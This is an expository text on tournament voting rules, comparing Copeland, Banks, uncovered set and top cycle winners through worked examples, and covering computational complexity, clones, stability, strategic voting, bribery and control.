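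Covered candidates cannot win, so we need not test them, but we must keep them in the table because they can affect whether other candidates win. Suppose a fifth candidate, E, joins the running example, beats B and loses to everyone else. A covers E, so E cannot win. But C is now a Banks winner, because it heads the chain C-D-E and no other candidate beats all three members. A loses to D, and B loses to E. Brandt and colleagues use this tournament with other labels.

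Grouping clones saves more work. A group of clones is a set of candidates who all have the same result against each candidate outside the set. We treat each group as a single candidate, find the winning groups, and then find the Banks winners inside each of those. In the running example, B and C are clones because both lose to A and both beat D. A beats the group, the group beats D, and D beats A, so all three win. Inside the group, B beats C. The Banks winners are therefore A, B and D, and we found them without listing chains. In the nine-candidate tournament with 27 maximal chains, checking four three-way cycles is enough to show that everyone wins.

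Finding the groups takes time proportional to the number of pairs, so Brandt and colleagues say that splitting a tournament never hurts and often helps. The remaining work depends mainly on the largest piece we cannot split. Bachmeier and colleagues found that many tournaments from real data split, although they used the method for a different calculation.

Testing a candidate with few losses is also easy. If x beats sixteen candidates and loses to three, the chain needs at most one member to stop each of those three, so there are at most 16³ = 4,096 combinations to try. A candidate with few wins is easy to test because few candidates can be in the chain. With five wins, there are only 2⁵ = 32 groups to check. Candidates with many wins and many losses are the hard cases.

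If these shortcuts are not enough, we can list every maximal chain with an algorithm from Gaspers and Mnich. It adds the candidates one at a time. If a new candidate fits into an existing chain, the algorithm inserts it. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps the old chain and also tries the new candidate at each position, dropping the members who conflict. It discards any result that is not maximal and uses a rule to avoid duplicates. The time between one complete chain and the next is at most proportional to m⁴, and the algorithm doesn't have to store all the chains it has found.

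To use any of these methods, we must already have the table. Dey considers cases where every comparison is expensive, such as clinical trials that compare two drugs. In the worst case, any method for finding all the Banks winners must make a number of comparisons proportional to m². To see why, suppose x beats a group of candidates who form a chain and loses to everyone else. Then x is a Banks winner exactly when each of those others loses to somebody in the chain. If one of them has beaten every member but the last, whom it hasn't yet faced, that comparison can decide whether x wins.

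### A harder rule

The *tournament equilibrium set*, which Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1990, always lies inside the set of Banks winners but is harder to compute. Its definition is recursive. The serious challengers of a candidate y are the winners under the same rule when only the candidates who beat y run. A candidate wins if they belong to a group that contains all the serious challengers of each of its members and has no smaller such group inside it.

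In the running example, only D beats A and only A beats B, so D is A's only serious challenger and A is B's only serious challenger. B and C both beat D, but B beats C, so B is D's only serious challenger. A and B both beat C, but A beats B, so A is C's only serious challenger. The smallest group is therefore A, B and D, the same as the Banks winners.

Researchers had known since 2007 that testing a candidate under this rule is NP-hard, but not exactly how hard. Dickey and Terzoglou (2026) proved in *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness* that it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and a PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in the class.

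The proof translates formulas with alternating conditions, such as "for every value of p there is a value of q that makes this true". A variable is true if its candidates are kept in the field and false if they are removed. For each variable, the translation adds a few candidates, two of whom face different sets of opponents, one with the variable's candidates and one without. Computing the rule requires finding the winners in both sets, which evaluates the rest of the formula for both values of the variable.

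Every Banks winner has a chain that serves as a short proof of winning. Under the tournament equilibrium set, winners may have no short proof unless NP equals PSPACE. But Dickey and Terzoglou also show that in the elections from their proof, one winner can be found in time proportional to the square of the number of candidates. It is still unknown whether a fast method can find a winner under this rule in every tournament.

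| Rule | Finding one winner | Testing a given candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Fast | Fast |
| Top cycle | Fast | Fast |
| Banks | Fast | NP-complete |
| Tournament equilibrium set | Unknown in general | PSPACE-complete |

### Does the difficulty matter in public elections?

Woeginger's theorem is a weak objection to the Banks rule for an election with ten candidates. Gaspers and Mnich's figures imply that ten candidates have at most 86 maximal chains and twenty have fewer than 30,000, few enough for a computer to list almost instantly. Listing them is unnecessary if there is a Condorcet winner, as there usually is in public elections.

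Explaining the result is a more serious problem. An official can justify a Banks winner by publishing a chain, and can tell a covered candidate which rival covers him or her. But some losers, like d in the seven-candidate example, are uncovered. To explain why d lost, the official has to show that every chain d might head fails, and this explanation can become very long as the number of candidates grows. Under Copeland's rule, any candidate can check the result by adding up the rows of the table.

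An election for one office could also use Hudry's procedure as the rule, without listing all the Banks winners. The order in which the procedure considers the candidates would determine which Banks winner takes office, so whoever chose that order would have an agenda setter's power. Drawing the order by lot would avoid this. In the running example, A would then win with probability 1/2, and B and D with probability 1/4 each. Voters might reasonably dislike leaving so much to chance, but any rule that uses only the tournament needs a lottery or some outside tie-break when three candidates form a cycle.

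The theorem matters in practice for a committee ranking hundreds of grant proposals. Hudry's procedure would still find one Banks winner within seconds. But the committee might be unable to finish the calculation if it wanted to choose among all the Banks winners by some further criterion, or had to tell each applicant whether their proposal was one.

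## How the four winning sets overlap and how far they narrow the field

Deciding whether a candidate is a Banks winner can take a very long time, so we want to know when an easier rule would choose the same candidates. We again assume that every pair has a winner. Llull's rule and Copeland's then agree, which leaves three winning sets to compare. We use a fourth, the uncovered set, to explain how they are related.

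### The uncovered set

The *uncovered set* consists of the candidates nobody covers, where x covers y if x beats y and everyone y beats. According to Brandt and colleagues, Fishburn (1977) and Miller (1980) independently proposed it as a rule. In the running example only C is covered, so the uncovered set is A, B and D.

We can also describe this set in terms of wins. A candidate is uncovered exactly when they can reach every other candidate in one or two steps, where each step is a win. Candidate x cannot reach y in one step exactly when y beats x, and cannot reach y in two steps exactly when y beats everyone x beats. Both conditions hold exactly when y covers x.

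A computer can run this test quickly by multiplying the table of ones and zeros by itself, which counts the two-step routes, and then adding the original table. In the running example, C's row then has a 1 for A, a 1 for D and a 0 for B, which shows that B covers C.

### Where each set lies

Copeland winners are always uncovered. If x covers y, then x beats y and everyone y beats, so x has at least one more win than y, and y cannot have the most wins.

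Banks winners are uncovered too, because anyone who covers the head of a chain can join that chain at the top.

The uncovered set lies inside the top cycle, because the top cycle contains every candidate who can reach all the others in any number of steps.

Suksompong's *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice* cites Jean-François Laslier's 1997 book on tournaments for these results and gives an example with six candidates. The candidates are numbered from 1 to 6, and each beats everyone with a higher number, except that 4 beats 1 and 5 beats 2. The table compares this election with two earlier ones.

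| Election | Copeland | Banks | Uncovered set | Top cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | A, B | A, B, D | A, B, D | A, B, C, D |
| Six candidates | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Seven candidates | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c, d | all seven |

### Candidates whom everyone ranks below another

The top cycle is the only rule in the table that can elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival, because such a candidate is covered.

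Brandt and Geist proved in 2014 that any other rule based on the tournament that avoids such candidates must also reject every covered one. The uncovered set is therefore the largest winning set that avoids such candidates, as Brandt and colleagues explain.

We can prove this by adapting McGarvey's way of building ballots. Suppose x covers y. We want ballots that produce the same tournament but in which every voter ranks x above y. As before, we add two ballots at a time that cancel out on the pairs we are not trying to settle.

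- To settle a result between two other candidates, we keep x directly above y on both ballots and move them together, as if they were one candidate.
- If x and y both beat z, or both lose to z, we again treat them as one candidate and settle both results at once.
- If x beats z and z beats y, we put x, z and y in that order at the top of one ballot and at the bottom of the other. The remaining candidates appear in opposite orders on the two ballots.

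The only other case, where y beats z and z beats x, cannot happen because x covers y. Every ballot ranks x above y, and the ballots' majorities match the tournament in every pair. A rule that elects y from this tournament therefore elects someone whom all these voters rank below x.

The drawback of this safety is that a rule that uses only the tournament has to reject C whether B beat C by 5 to 0 or by 3 to 2. In a large electorate, it might reject C even though nearly half the voters prefer C to B.

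### When Copeland and Banks winners are different people

The Copeland and Banks winners all lie in the uncovered set, but the two sets of winners may have no candidate in common. Brandt and Grundbacher report that in 1986 Moulin found a tournament of 13 candidates where this happens, and that in 1999 Hudry proved that no smaller one exists.

We can build a tournament of this size from the seven-candidate example, where d is uncovered but not a Banks winner. We replace e with a group E of three candidates who form a cycle among themselves and each have the same results against outsiders as e had. We do the same for f and g.

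| Candidate | Beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, d, all of F and G | 8 |
| b | c, d, all of E and G | 8 |
| c | a, d, all of E and F | 8 |
| d | all of E, F and G | 9 |
| Each member of E | a, all of F, one member of E | 5 |
| Each member of F | b, all of G, one member of F | 5 |
| Each member of G | c, all of E, one member of G | 5 |

Now d is the only Copeland winner, but the Banks winners are still a, b and c. A chain headed by d would need a member of each group, and any three candidates taken one from each group form a cycle.

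Three voters can produce this result. In the three ballots from the seven-candidate example, we replace e, f and g with their groups, ordering each group so that its members form a cycle. All three voters then rank d sixth out of thirteen, and a, b and c each beat d by two votes to one.

Electing d here is hard to defend. In the original example, d had three wins and a, b and c had four each. Tripling the bottom three candidates gave d six more wins but a, b and c only four more each, although it reversed no majority comparison involving d.

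Brandt, Dau and Seedig (2015), in *Bounds on the Disparity and Separation of Tournament Solutions*, used exhaustive computer searches to look for the smallest tournaments where two rules differ and the smallest where they have no winner in common. For the rules here, the numbers of candidates are:

| Rules | Smallest field where they differ | Smallest field with no shared winner |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland and Banks | 4 | 13 |
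| Copeland and uncovered set | 4 | Never happens |
| Banks and uncovered set | 7 | Never happens |
| Any of these and top cycle | 4 | Never happens |

Brandt and Grundbacher describe a more extreme case with 36 candidates. Nine of them have 19 wins each, but the Banks winners are the other 27, who have 17 each, below the average of 17.5. The nine have the same results among themselves as in the earlier tournament, which has 27 maximal chains of four members each. For each chain, one of the other 27 candidates beats all four members. The remaining results ensure that adding outsiders to a chain does not make any of the nine a Banks winner.

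Such cases are carefully constructed, and a committee is unlikely to encounter one by chance. But they show that Copeland's rule can't be relied on to find a Banks winner. Hudry's procedure always finds one and is almost as quick.

### Large random tournaments

A rule that elects nearly everyone is of little use, even if we can justify each winner well. One way to test whether a rule does this is to decide every pair by a coin toss.

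For x to cover y, x must beat y, and no third candidate may both lose to y and beat x. The first condition holds with probability 1/2, and each third candidate meets the second with probability 3/4. With m candidates, the expected number of pairs in which one covers the other is m(m−1)/2 × (3/4)ᵐ⁻², or about 4.5 for ten candidates, 0.14 for thirty and 0.001 for fifty. With fifty candidates, the uncovered set and the top cycle therefore both contain everyone more than 99.8% of the time.

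The Banks rule narrows large fields no better. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* reports Fey's 2008 proof that the rule almost always elects every candidate in a large random tournament. A rough calculation with 1,000 candidates shows why. A typical candidate heads billions of chains of fifteen members, and the chance that a given outsider beats all fifteen is 1 in 32,768. The chance that no outsider beats every member of a given chain is therefore about 97%, and the candidate needs only one such chain to win.

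Copeland's rule is more selective because it elects only the candidates with the top score, but ties for first place are common in small fields. Two or more candidates share the top score in 25% of all possible tournaments with three candidates, 50% with four and 41% with five.

Some winning sets are large because the rules that produce them have properties that theorists want. The top cycle, for example, satisfies stability, the condition described earlier on how winning sets in different fields must fit together. Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2019), in *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory*, cite a theorem that any stable rule elects at least half the candidates on average.

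### How often real elections have cycles

Coin tosses are a poor model of voting because a voter who ranks A first helps A against every rival at once, so the results of different pairs are related. If a large electorate submits random rankings of three candidates, a cycle occurs about 9% of the time, compared with 25% for coin tosses. With four candidates, there is no Condorcet winner about 18% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. These are also the frequencies of first-place ties under Copeland's rule, because with three or four candidates such a tie occurs exactly when there is no Condorcet winner.

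Real voters agree with one another more than random rankings do, and cycles are even rarer among them. In Holliday's count of American elections, fewer than 0.7% had no Condorcet winner. Leaving aside majority ties, at most that share could have had a tie for the highest Copeland score. Barbaro and Kurella found no robust cycle in their surveys. If the true rate of cycles were 2%, a random sample of 253 elections would have less than a 1% chance of containing none. Their elections are not a random sample, but it would be surprising if cycles were common in similar elections.

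Winning sets also tend to be small when there is a cycle. Seedig (2015), in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, notes that the top cycle very rarely has more than three members in real data. A three-member top cycle is a simple cycle, so every rule here elects all three candidates. Brandt and Seedig (2016), in *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions*, contrast discouraging theorems about random tournaments with studies of real preferences.

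The choice among these rules will therefore seldom affect who wins a public election. This evidence applies much less to a committee comparing forty similar grant proposals.

### Margin of victory

When a winning set is large, we can ask how secure each winner's place is. Brill and colleagues define a winner's *margin of victory* as the smallest number of pairwise results we would have to reverse to remove that candidate from the set. A loser's margin is minus the smallest number of reversals needed to bring that candidate in.

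In the running example, every candidate has a margin of 1 or −1 under each rule, so the margins do not separate the winners. The six-candidate election, which Brill and colleagues also use, gives a clearer result:

| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Banks | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Uncovered set | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
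| Top cycle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If candidate 1 had beaten 4, it would have been the Condorcet winner, so reversing that one result would remove every other winner under the last three rules. Removing 1 under those rules takes two reversals. For example, 4 would have been the Condorcet winner if it had also beaten 2 and 3. Choosing the candidate with the largest margin therefore leaves only candidate 1 under each of these rules.

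Reversing a few majority comparisons is often enough to make a losing candidate win. One reversal is always enough for the top cycle, because a candidate who beats any member of it can reach every other candidate through a chain of wins. With m candidates, Copeland's rule can require as many as m−2 reversals, while the Banks rule and the uncovered set require at most log₂ m, rounded up, which is ten for 1,000 candidates.

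To see why ten is enough, we set the loser x aside and choose a candidate who beats at least half of the others. Among those who beat this candidate, we choose one who beats at least half of the others in that group, and we continue until nobody is left. Each choice at least halves the group, so we make at most ten. The chosen candidates form a chain, because each beats all those chosen earlier, and everyone else except x loses to at least one of them. If we let x beat all the chosen candidates, x heads a chain and no candidate beats everyone in it, so x becomes a Banks winner.

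*Margin of Victory in Tournaments* tests how far this method narrows the field. The experiment used six models and six field sizes, from 5 to 30 candidates, with 100 tournaments for each combination. Two models generated the pairwise results directly, by fair or biased coin tosses. The other four started from the rankings of 51 simulated voters, which ranged from unrelated to clustered around a common order.

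For the uncovered set, an average of about 2 candidates had the largest margin in the coin-toss models and 1.4 in the models where voters submitted rankings. This average did not grow with the number of candidates and was nearly as small as the number of Copeland winners. For the top cycle, a single candidate had the largest margin in about 73% of cases, but in the rest many candidates usually shared it. On average, slightly under half the members of the top cycle had the largest margin. The experiment did not include the Banks rule because its margins are too hard to compute.

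These averages make the uncovered set the better starting point. Refining the top cycle also adds little to Copeland's rule, because candidates with equal Copeland scores always have equal margins under the top cycle, and a higher score never gives a smaller margin. Margins under the uncovered set and the Banks rule can order candidates differently from their Copeland scores. In one nine-candidate example, a candidate with three wins has a margin of 2 under both rules, while a candidate with four wins has a margin of 1.

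The margin is based on reversed majority comparisons rather than changed ballots, so a margin of 2 does not mean that two voters could change the outcome. Reversing a 5–0 result counts the same as reversing a 3–2 result, unless we use the weighted version, which gives each reversal its own weight. Even the weighted version treats the pairs separately, although one voter who moves a candidate from the top of the ballot to the bottom can reverse several close results at once. The margin is still a reasonable way to rank winners by how firmly the majority comparisons support them.

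### Explaining a result with a few comparisons

Some of the majority results can be enough to guarantee that a candidate wins, whatever the other results are. Contet and colleagues (2025) show that m−1 results always suffice for a winner in the uncovered set, as they do for the top cycle. For a Copeland winner with s wins who is not a Condorcet winner, the smallest number that suffices is (m−1)(m−1−s).

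For A in the running example, this formula gives 3 × (3−2) = 3. A suitable explanation is that A beats B, A beats C, and B beats D. Suppose we know nothing about the other three comparisons:

- A has at least two wins, and each of the others has lost at least once and so has at most two. A is therefore a Copeland winner.
- A reaches B and C in one step and D in two, so A is in the uncovered set and the top cycle.
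- Only D could have beaten A, and D lost to B. The chain A-B therefore proves that A is a Banks winner.

An official could publish these three results instead of the full table, and they would justify A's place under every rule here.

Losing candidates are more likely than winners to want an explanation. In *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026) look for the smallest set of results that guarantees a candidate's defeat. In the running example, C's losses to A and B are enough under Copeland's rule. C can then have at most one win, but six comparisons among four candidates give an average of 1.5 wins per candidate, so another candidate must have at least two.

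Showing that B covers C takes three results: A beats C, B beats C, and B beats D. Since C loses to A and B, it could have beaten only D, which B also beats. The same three results exclude C under the Banks rule.

With m candidates, explaining why one lost takes m−1 pairwise results for the uncovered set and at most m for Copeland's rule. The top cycle can require many more, because the explanation has to show that every member of some group beats everyone outside it. With ten candidates, explaining a loss under the top cycle can take 25 results, compared with nine for explaining a win.

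Contet and colleagues cite research on procedural justice, which finds that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they consider the process fair. They measure only how short an explanation can be, and leave the question of which explanations people prefer to future studies.

Neither paper deals with the Banks rule. In the seven-candidate example, six results would be enough to explain why a covered candidate loses. To explain why d, who is uncovered, loses, we can use twelve of the 21 results: d's three losses to a, b and c, the three results in the cycle of e, f and g, and the wins of a over f and g, b over e and g, and c over e and f.

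## Clones, removed candidates and strategic ballots

In the running example, C wins under neither Copeland's rule nor the Banks rule, but Copeland's result depends on whether C runs. Without C, the other candidates A, B and D form a cycle and tie with one win each. When C enters, A and B each gain a win and D does not, so only A and B win. The Banks rule elects A, B and D whether or not C runs.

### Clones on the ballot

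All five voters rank C directly below B. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman called groups like B and C "clones", meaning that no voter ranks an outsider between two members. He proposed that removing one clone should not change which outsiders win or whether a member of the group wins. This condition is now called independence of clones.

Plurality violates independence of clones because clones split the vote. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* gives the example of Oregon's 1934 election for governor. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. Zimmerman received 95,519 votes and Dunne received 86,923, so the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677.

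Copeland's rule has a different problem, because candidates can gain wins by beating extra clones. When C enters, A and B each gain a win by beating C. A's supporters would do even better if three clones of B ran and formed a cycle. A would then have three wins, each clone two and D one, so A would win alone. But if one clone beat the other two, it would also have three wins and would tie with A. A's chances therefore depend on how the clones do against each other, even though A beats all of them.

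The weakness is more serious in a committee that votes on drafts of a text than in a public election, because anyone can submit a slightly altered copy of someone else's draft, while recruiting a clone as a candidate takes some effort.

### The best clones from the best groups

Independence of clones does not require the right clone to win. Suppose twelve voters submit these ballots:

| Voters | Ballot |
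|---|---|
| 3 | P-Q-R-S |
| 2 | Q-P-R-S |
| 4 | R-S-Q-P |
| 3 | S-Q-P-R |

P and Q are clones. Instant runoff eliminates Q first, then S, and elects P. It would also elect P if Q had not run, as independence of clones requires. But nine of the twelve voters prefer Q to P. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* suggests such outcomes may be one reason American parties still hold primaries before elections that use instant runoff.

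*Composition-consistency*, which Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier introduced in 1996, is a stricter condition. We first apply the rule to the groups of clones, treating each group as a single candidate, and then apply it again within each winning group. The winners must be the same as when all the candidates run together. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) describes this as choosing the best variant of the best project, whether we decide in two stages or one.

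Clones in the tournament share the same result against every outsider, but voters need not rank them next to each other. In the earlier three-voter election with the ballots A-B-D-C, B-C-D-A and C-A-D-B, each of A, B and C beats D, so they are clones in the tournament even though every voter ranks D between two of them. Laffond and colleagues showed that, for any tournament with clones, some set of ballots produces that tournament and keeps the clones together.

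In the running example, composition-consistency requires the winners to be A, B and D, the result we got earlier by treating B and C as a single candidate.

| Rule | Winners | Composition-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A, B | No |
| Top cycle | A, B, C, D | Weakly |
| Uncovered set | A, B, D | Yes |
| Banks | A, B, D | Yes |

The weak version requires only that changing the results inside a group affects neither which outsiders win nor whether the group has a winner. Copeland's rule fails even this, as the three clones of B show. The top cycle meets the requirement. If a group, treated as one candidate, is in the top cycle along with some outsiders, all its members win. If it beats every outsider, only members can win. If it is outside the top cycle, none of them win. Neither the results inside the group nor the number of clones affects which case applies.

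To prove that the Banks rule is fully composition-consistent, suppose x belongs to a group X.

- If x is a Banks winner, x heads a chain such that no candidate beats every member. The groups with members in the chain also form a chain, with X at the top, and no group beats all of them. So X wins the first stage. If someone in X beat all the members of X in the chain, that candidate would also beat the rest of the chain, as x does, which is impossible. So x wins inside X.
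- If X wins the first stage and x wins inside X, we take a chain that proves each. We join x's chain inside X to one member of each group below X. Nobody beats every member of the combined chain, so x is a Banks winner.

### When losers withdraw

Candidates other than clones can also affect the result. The stability condition covers losing candidates of every kind. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Seedig and colleagues, 2020) divides it into two requirements: removing losers must leave the winning set unchanged, and if two fields have the same winning set, the combined field must have it too.

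Copeland's rule fails the first requirement because it elects only A when we rerun it on A and B alone. If only C withdraws, D joins the winners. Removing losing candidates can therefore make a winner lose or another loser win.

A newcomer can also displace a winner who beats it. Suppose five candidates have two wins each, and a sixth enters who loses to one of them, x, but beats the other four. The newcomer now has four wins and x has three, so the newcomer wins alone. *Split Cycle* notes that when the number of voters is odd, this can happen only with six or more candidates.

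The Banks rule also violates stability. In the earlier election with E as a fifth candidate, C is a Banks winner only because E beats B. E loses, but if E withdraws, C is no longer a winner.

But the withdrawal of losers never creates a new Banks winner. Suppose x wins after some losers withdraw. Then x heads a chain, and no remaining candidate beats every member of it. We extend this chain in the original field until it is maximal. The candidate at the top of the extended chain is a Banks winner in the original field and so did not withdraw. If that candidate were not x, it would be a remaining candidate that beats every member of x's chain, and there is none. So x is at the top of the extended chain and was already a winner.

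The top cycle satisfies both requirements. Removing losers leaves it unchanged, as we saw for the Smith set. If the same group is the top cycle of two fields, its members beat everyone else in both, so the group is dominant in the combined field. No smaller set is dominant there, because it would also be dominant in each original field, where the group is already the smallest dominant set.

A committee that publishes a shortlist has a practical reason to want stability, since it should not have to reconsider the list when an unsuccessful applicant withdraws. E loses to everyone except B, so it would be a weak defence of the Banks rule to say that E's win over B was evidence in C's favour.

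Another rule, the *bipartisan set*, is both stable and composition-consistent. It is based on a game in which two parties each secretly nominate a candidate, and the party whose nominee beats the other's wins. If no pair of candidates is tied, there is exactly one best way to choose a nominee at random, and the rule elects every candidate who has a positive chance of being nominated. In the running example, these are A, B and D, each with a chance of 1/3. Brandt and colleagues prove that no stable rule based on the tournament is more selective.

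### Comparing winning sets

Voters can also change the result by submitting false rankings. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no reasonable rule can prevent this if it always names one winner from three or more candidates. Brandt (2010) argues in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* that requiring a single winner is unreasonable if the rule may use only the ballots. For example, when two voters rank two candidates in opposite orders, a fair rule has to declare a tie.

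If a rule can elect several candidates, we need to decide when a voter prefers one winning set to another. A voter's ranking of the candidates does not settle this. For example, a voter who ranks A-B-C may or may not prefer a tie between A and C to a certain win for B.

Jerry Kelly proposed a very cautious comparison in 1977. A voter prefers the set X to a different set Y only if they like every member of X at least as much as every member of Y. As *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) points out, two sets that we can compare in this way share at most one candidate. Fishburn's comparison, which Brandt and Lederer used to characterize the top cycle, ranks more pairs of sets because it does not compare the candidates in both sets with one another. For a voter who ranks A-B-C:

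| X | Y | Kelly | Fishburn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | Prefers X | Prefers X |
| A, B | B, C | Prefers X | Prefers X |
| A, B | A, B, C | No comparison | Prefers X |
| A, C | B | No comparison | No comparison |

The third row shows how the two comparisons differ. If a chairperson with a fixed ranking breaks ties, removing C can only replace C with A or B, which helps the voter. Kelly's comparison allows for a voter who knows nothing about the tie-break, which could be a lottery that nearly always picks A from all three candidates but B from just A and B.

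Under either comparison, a rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a winning set they prefer by submitting a false ballot. Fewer changes count as improvements under Kelly's comparison, so strategyproofness is easier to achieve.

### A false ballot under Copeland's rule

Copeland's rule fails even Kelly's test. In the running example, A and B tie when everyone votes honestly. If the D-A-B-C voter submits A-D-B-C instead, A beats D by 3 to 2 and becomes the Condorcet winner. This voter prefers A to B, so they do better when A wins outright than when A and B tie.

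The same false ballot is not a successful manipulation under the Banks rule or the top cycle. Under both rules, the winning set includes D, the voter's favourite, when the voter is honest. Making A the only winner removes D from that set, so the change is not an improvement under either Kelly's or Fishburn's comparison.

Brandt and colleagues note in their survey that a voter can manipulate any tournament rule that always elects a Condorcet winner but sometimes picks a single winner when there is none. Suppose the rule elects x alone, although y beats x. We can construct ballots for this tournament so that each candidate who beats y does so by one vote. We use McGarvey's pairs of ballots for all the results except y's losses, then add one voter who ranks the candidates who beat y first, followed by y, x and the rest. If this voter moves y to the top, y beats everyone and wins alone, which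 the voter prefers to x winning.

Copeland's rule can pick a single winner in this way once there are five candidates. The Banks rule never does, so this argument does not apply to it.

### The top cycle and the open question about the Banks rule

| Rule | Strategyproof under Kelly's comparison | Strategyproof under Fishburn's |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | No | No |
| Top cycle | Yes | Yes |
| Uncovered set | Yes | No |
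| Banks | Open in 2024 | No |

The last column follows from a theorem that Brandt and Geist proved with the help of a computer in 2014. No rule based only on the tournament can be strategyproof under Fishburn's comparison and also exclude every candidate whom all voters rank below the same rival. The top cycle is strategyproof in this sense but can elect such a candidate, as it does with C in the running example. The theorem does not apply to Bordes's remedy of removing such candidates first, because that remedy uses the vote totals.

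Under Kelly's comparison, the two goals are compatible. Brandt proves that a stable rule is strategyproof in this sense if extra support never hurts a winner. He first shows that moving a loser down a ballot never changes the winning set. The loser still loses, because otherwise moving it back up would hurt a winner. By stability, both elections then have the same winners as the election without that candidate.

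Suppose that a false ballot changes the winning set from Y to X, and that the voter prefers X. Let m be the voter's least favourite member of X. The voter honestly ranks every member of X at m or above, and every member of Y at m or below. We construct another ballot that puts m and the candidates honestly ranked above it first, in the order of the false ballot, and the rest below them in their honest order.

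If we start from the honest ballot, nobody in Y falls behind anyone they were ahead of, so only losers move down and Y still wins. If we start from the false ballot, the same is true of X, so X still wins. But one ballot cannot produce two different winning sets, so the manipulation is impossible. Brandt adds that the argument covers groups of voters who coordinate their false ballots.

This proof covers the top cycle and the bipartisan set, but not the Banks rule, which is not stable. Another theorem of Brandt's covers some unstable rules. Under this theorem, a rule is strategyproof if it always elects at least the winners of a second, strategyproof rule, and elects nobody else whenever that second rule picks a single winner. The uncovered set qualifies because it contains the bipartisan set, and both pick a single winner exactly when there is a Condorcet winner.

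The Banks rule cannot be shown to qualify in the same way, because its winners do not always include the bipartisan set. In Brandt and Grundbacher's tournament with 36 candidates, the Banks rule rejects exactly the nine candidates in the bipartisan set. Brandt and colleagues listed the case of the Banks rule as unknown in 2016, and Brandt and Grundbacher still described it as an open problem in a draft dated October 2024.

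Even a positive answer would be only a modest recommendation. Any rule that always elects more than half of the candidates plus one passes Kelly's test, because any two of its winning sets share at least two candidates and so cannot be compared. An election for one office also needs a tie-break. If voters know the tie-break, the combined procedure always produces one winner, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

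### Ballots with equal rankings

These positive results also assume that voters rank all the candidates without ties. Brandt proves that if voters may rank candidates as equals, every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is open to manipulation under Kelly's comparison when there are three or more candidates. For three candidates, he uses nine voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | B and C equal, then A |
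| 2 | A and C equal, then B |
| 2 | A and B equal, then C |
| 1 | A-B-C |
| 1 | B-C-A |
| 1 | C-A-B |

The ballots treat the three candidates alike, so we can suppose that B is among the winners. The two voters who rank B last and are indifferent between the others switch to A-C-B, one after the other. After both have switched, A beats B by 4 to 3 and beats C by 5 to 4, so A wins alone. If the first switch removes B from the winners, the first voter gains. If not, the second switch removes B, and the second voter gains.

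Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021), in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, consider rules that use only the number of voters who prefer each candidate to each other one. Suppose such a rule is strategyproof when voters may rank candidates equally, and never elects a candidate when another is better for some voters and worse for none. They show that its winners must then include at least one of each voter's favourites. Even in a large electorate, a single voter could therefore make a winner of a candidate whom everyone else ranks last.

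### Bribery and control

Even if a rule can be manipulated, finding a manipulation that works may take too much computation. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Constructive Control*, by Piotr Faliszewski and three colleagues, studies this defence for Copeland's rule at each value of α, the credit each candidate receives for a majority tie.

In the bribery problem, someone may rewrite up to k ballots and wants to know whether this can make a chosen candidate win. In control problems, a chairperson adds, removes or divides up candidates or voters without changing the ballots. Examples of control include redrawing districts and holding an election on a day that suits some voters better than others. Each problem also has a destructive version, in which the aim is to stop a candidate from winning.

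Faliszewski and colleagues prove that both versions of bribery are NP-hard for every fraction α from 0 to 1. For control that aims to make a candidate win, the value of α matters:

| Value of α | Making a candidate win by control |
|---|---|
| 0 (only wins count) | Hard, except by adding any number of candidates |
| Between 0 and 1, including the usual 1/2 | Hard for every standard type of control |
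| 1 (Llull's rule) | Hard, except by adding any number of candidates |

Suppose a chairperson wants p to win and can add any newcomers from a list. The exception is easy because, when α is 0 or 1, each newcomer gives p either a whole point or nothing. A newcomer who gives p nothing never helps p, and one who gives p a point never hurts p against the others, because nobody can gain more than one point from a newcomer. So the chairperson adds everyone who gives p a point, then keeps removing newcomers who outscore p until no remaining newcomer does. With α = 1/2, a newcomer who ties with p gives p half a point, which may help p against one rival and hurt p against another, so this method fails.

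The usual version of Copeland's rule was the first natural system with an easy winner calculation to be proved resistant to every standard type of constructive control. Stopping a candidate is often much easier. Suppose the chairperson may remove up to k other candidates to stop p. Some rival r must overtake p, and each removal changes the gap between r and p by an amount that does not depend on the other removals. For each possible r, the chairperson can therefore make the k removals that help r most. Helping p to win is harder because p must catch up with every rival at once, and removing one candidate may help p against some rivals but not others.

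These theorems protect only against a method that works quickly on every possible election. They give no protection in small elections such as the running example, where a voter can try all 24 possible rankings. A chairperson who favours A has eight ways to choose which of the other candidates to exclude, and excluding D is enough because A beats B and C. Even in a large election, the particular case may be easy to solve, or a rough method may find a successful bribe even though it is not guaranteed to.

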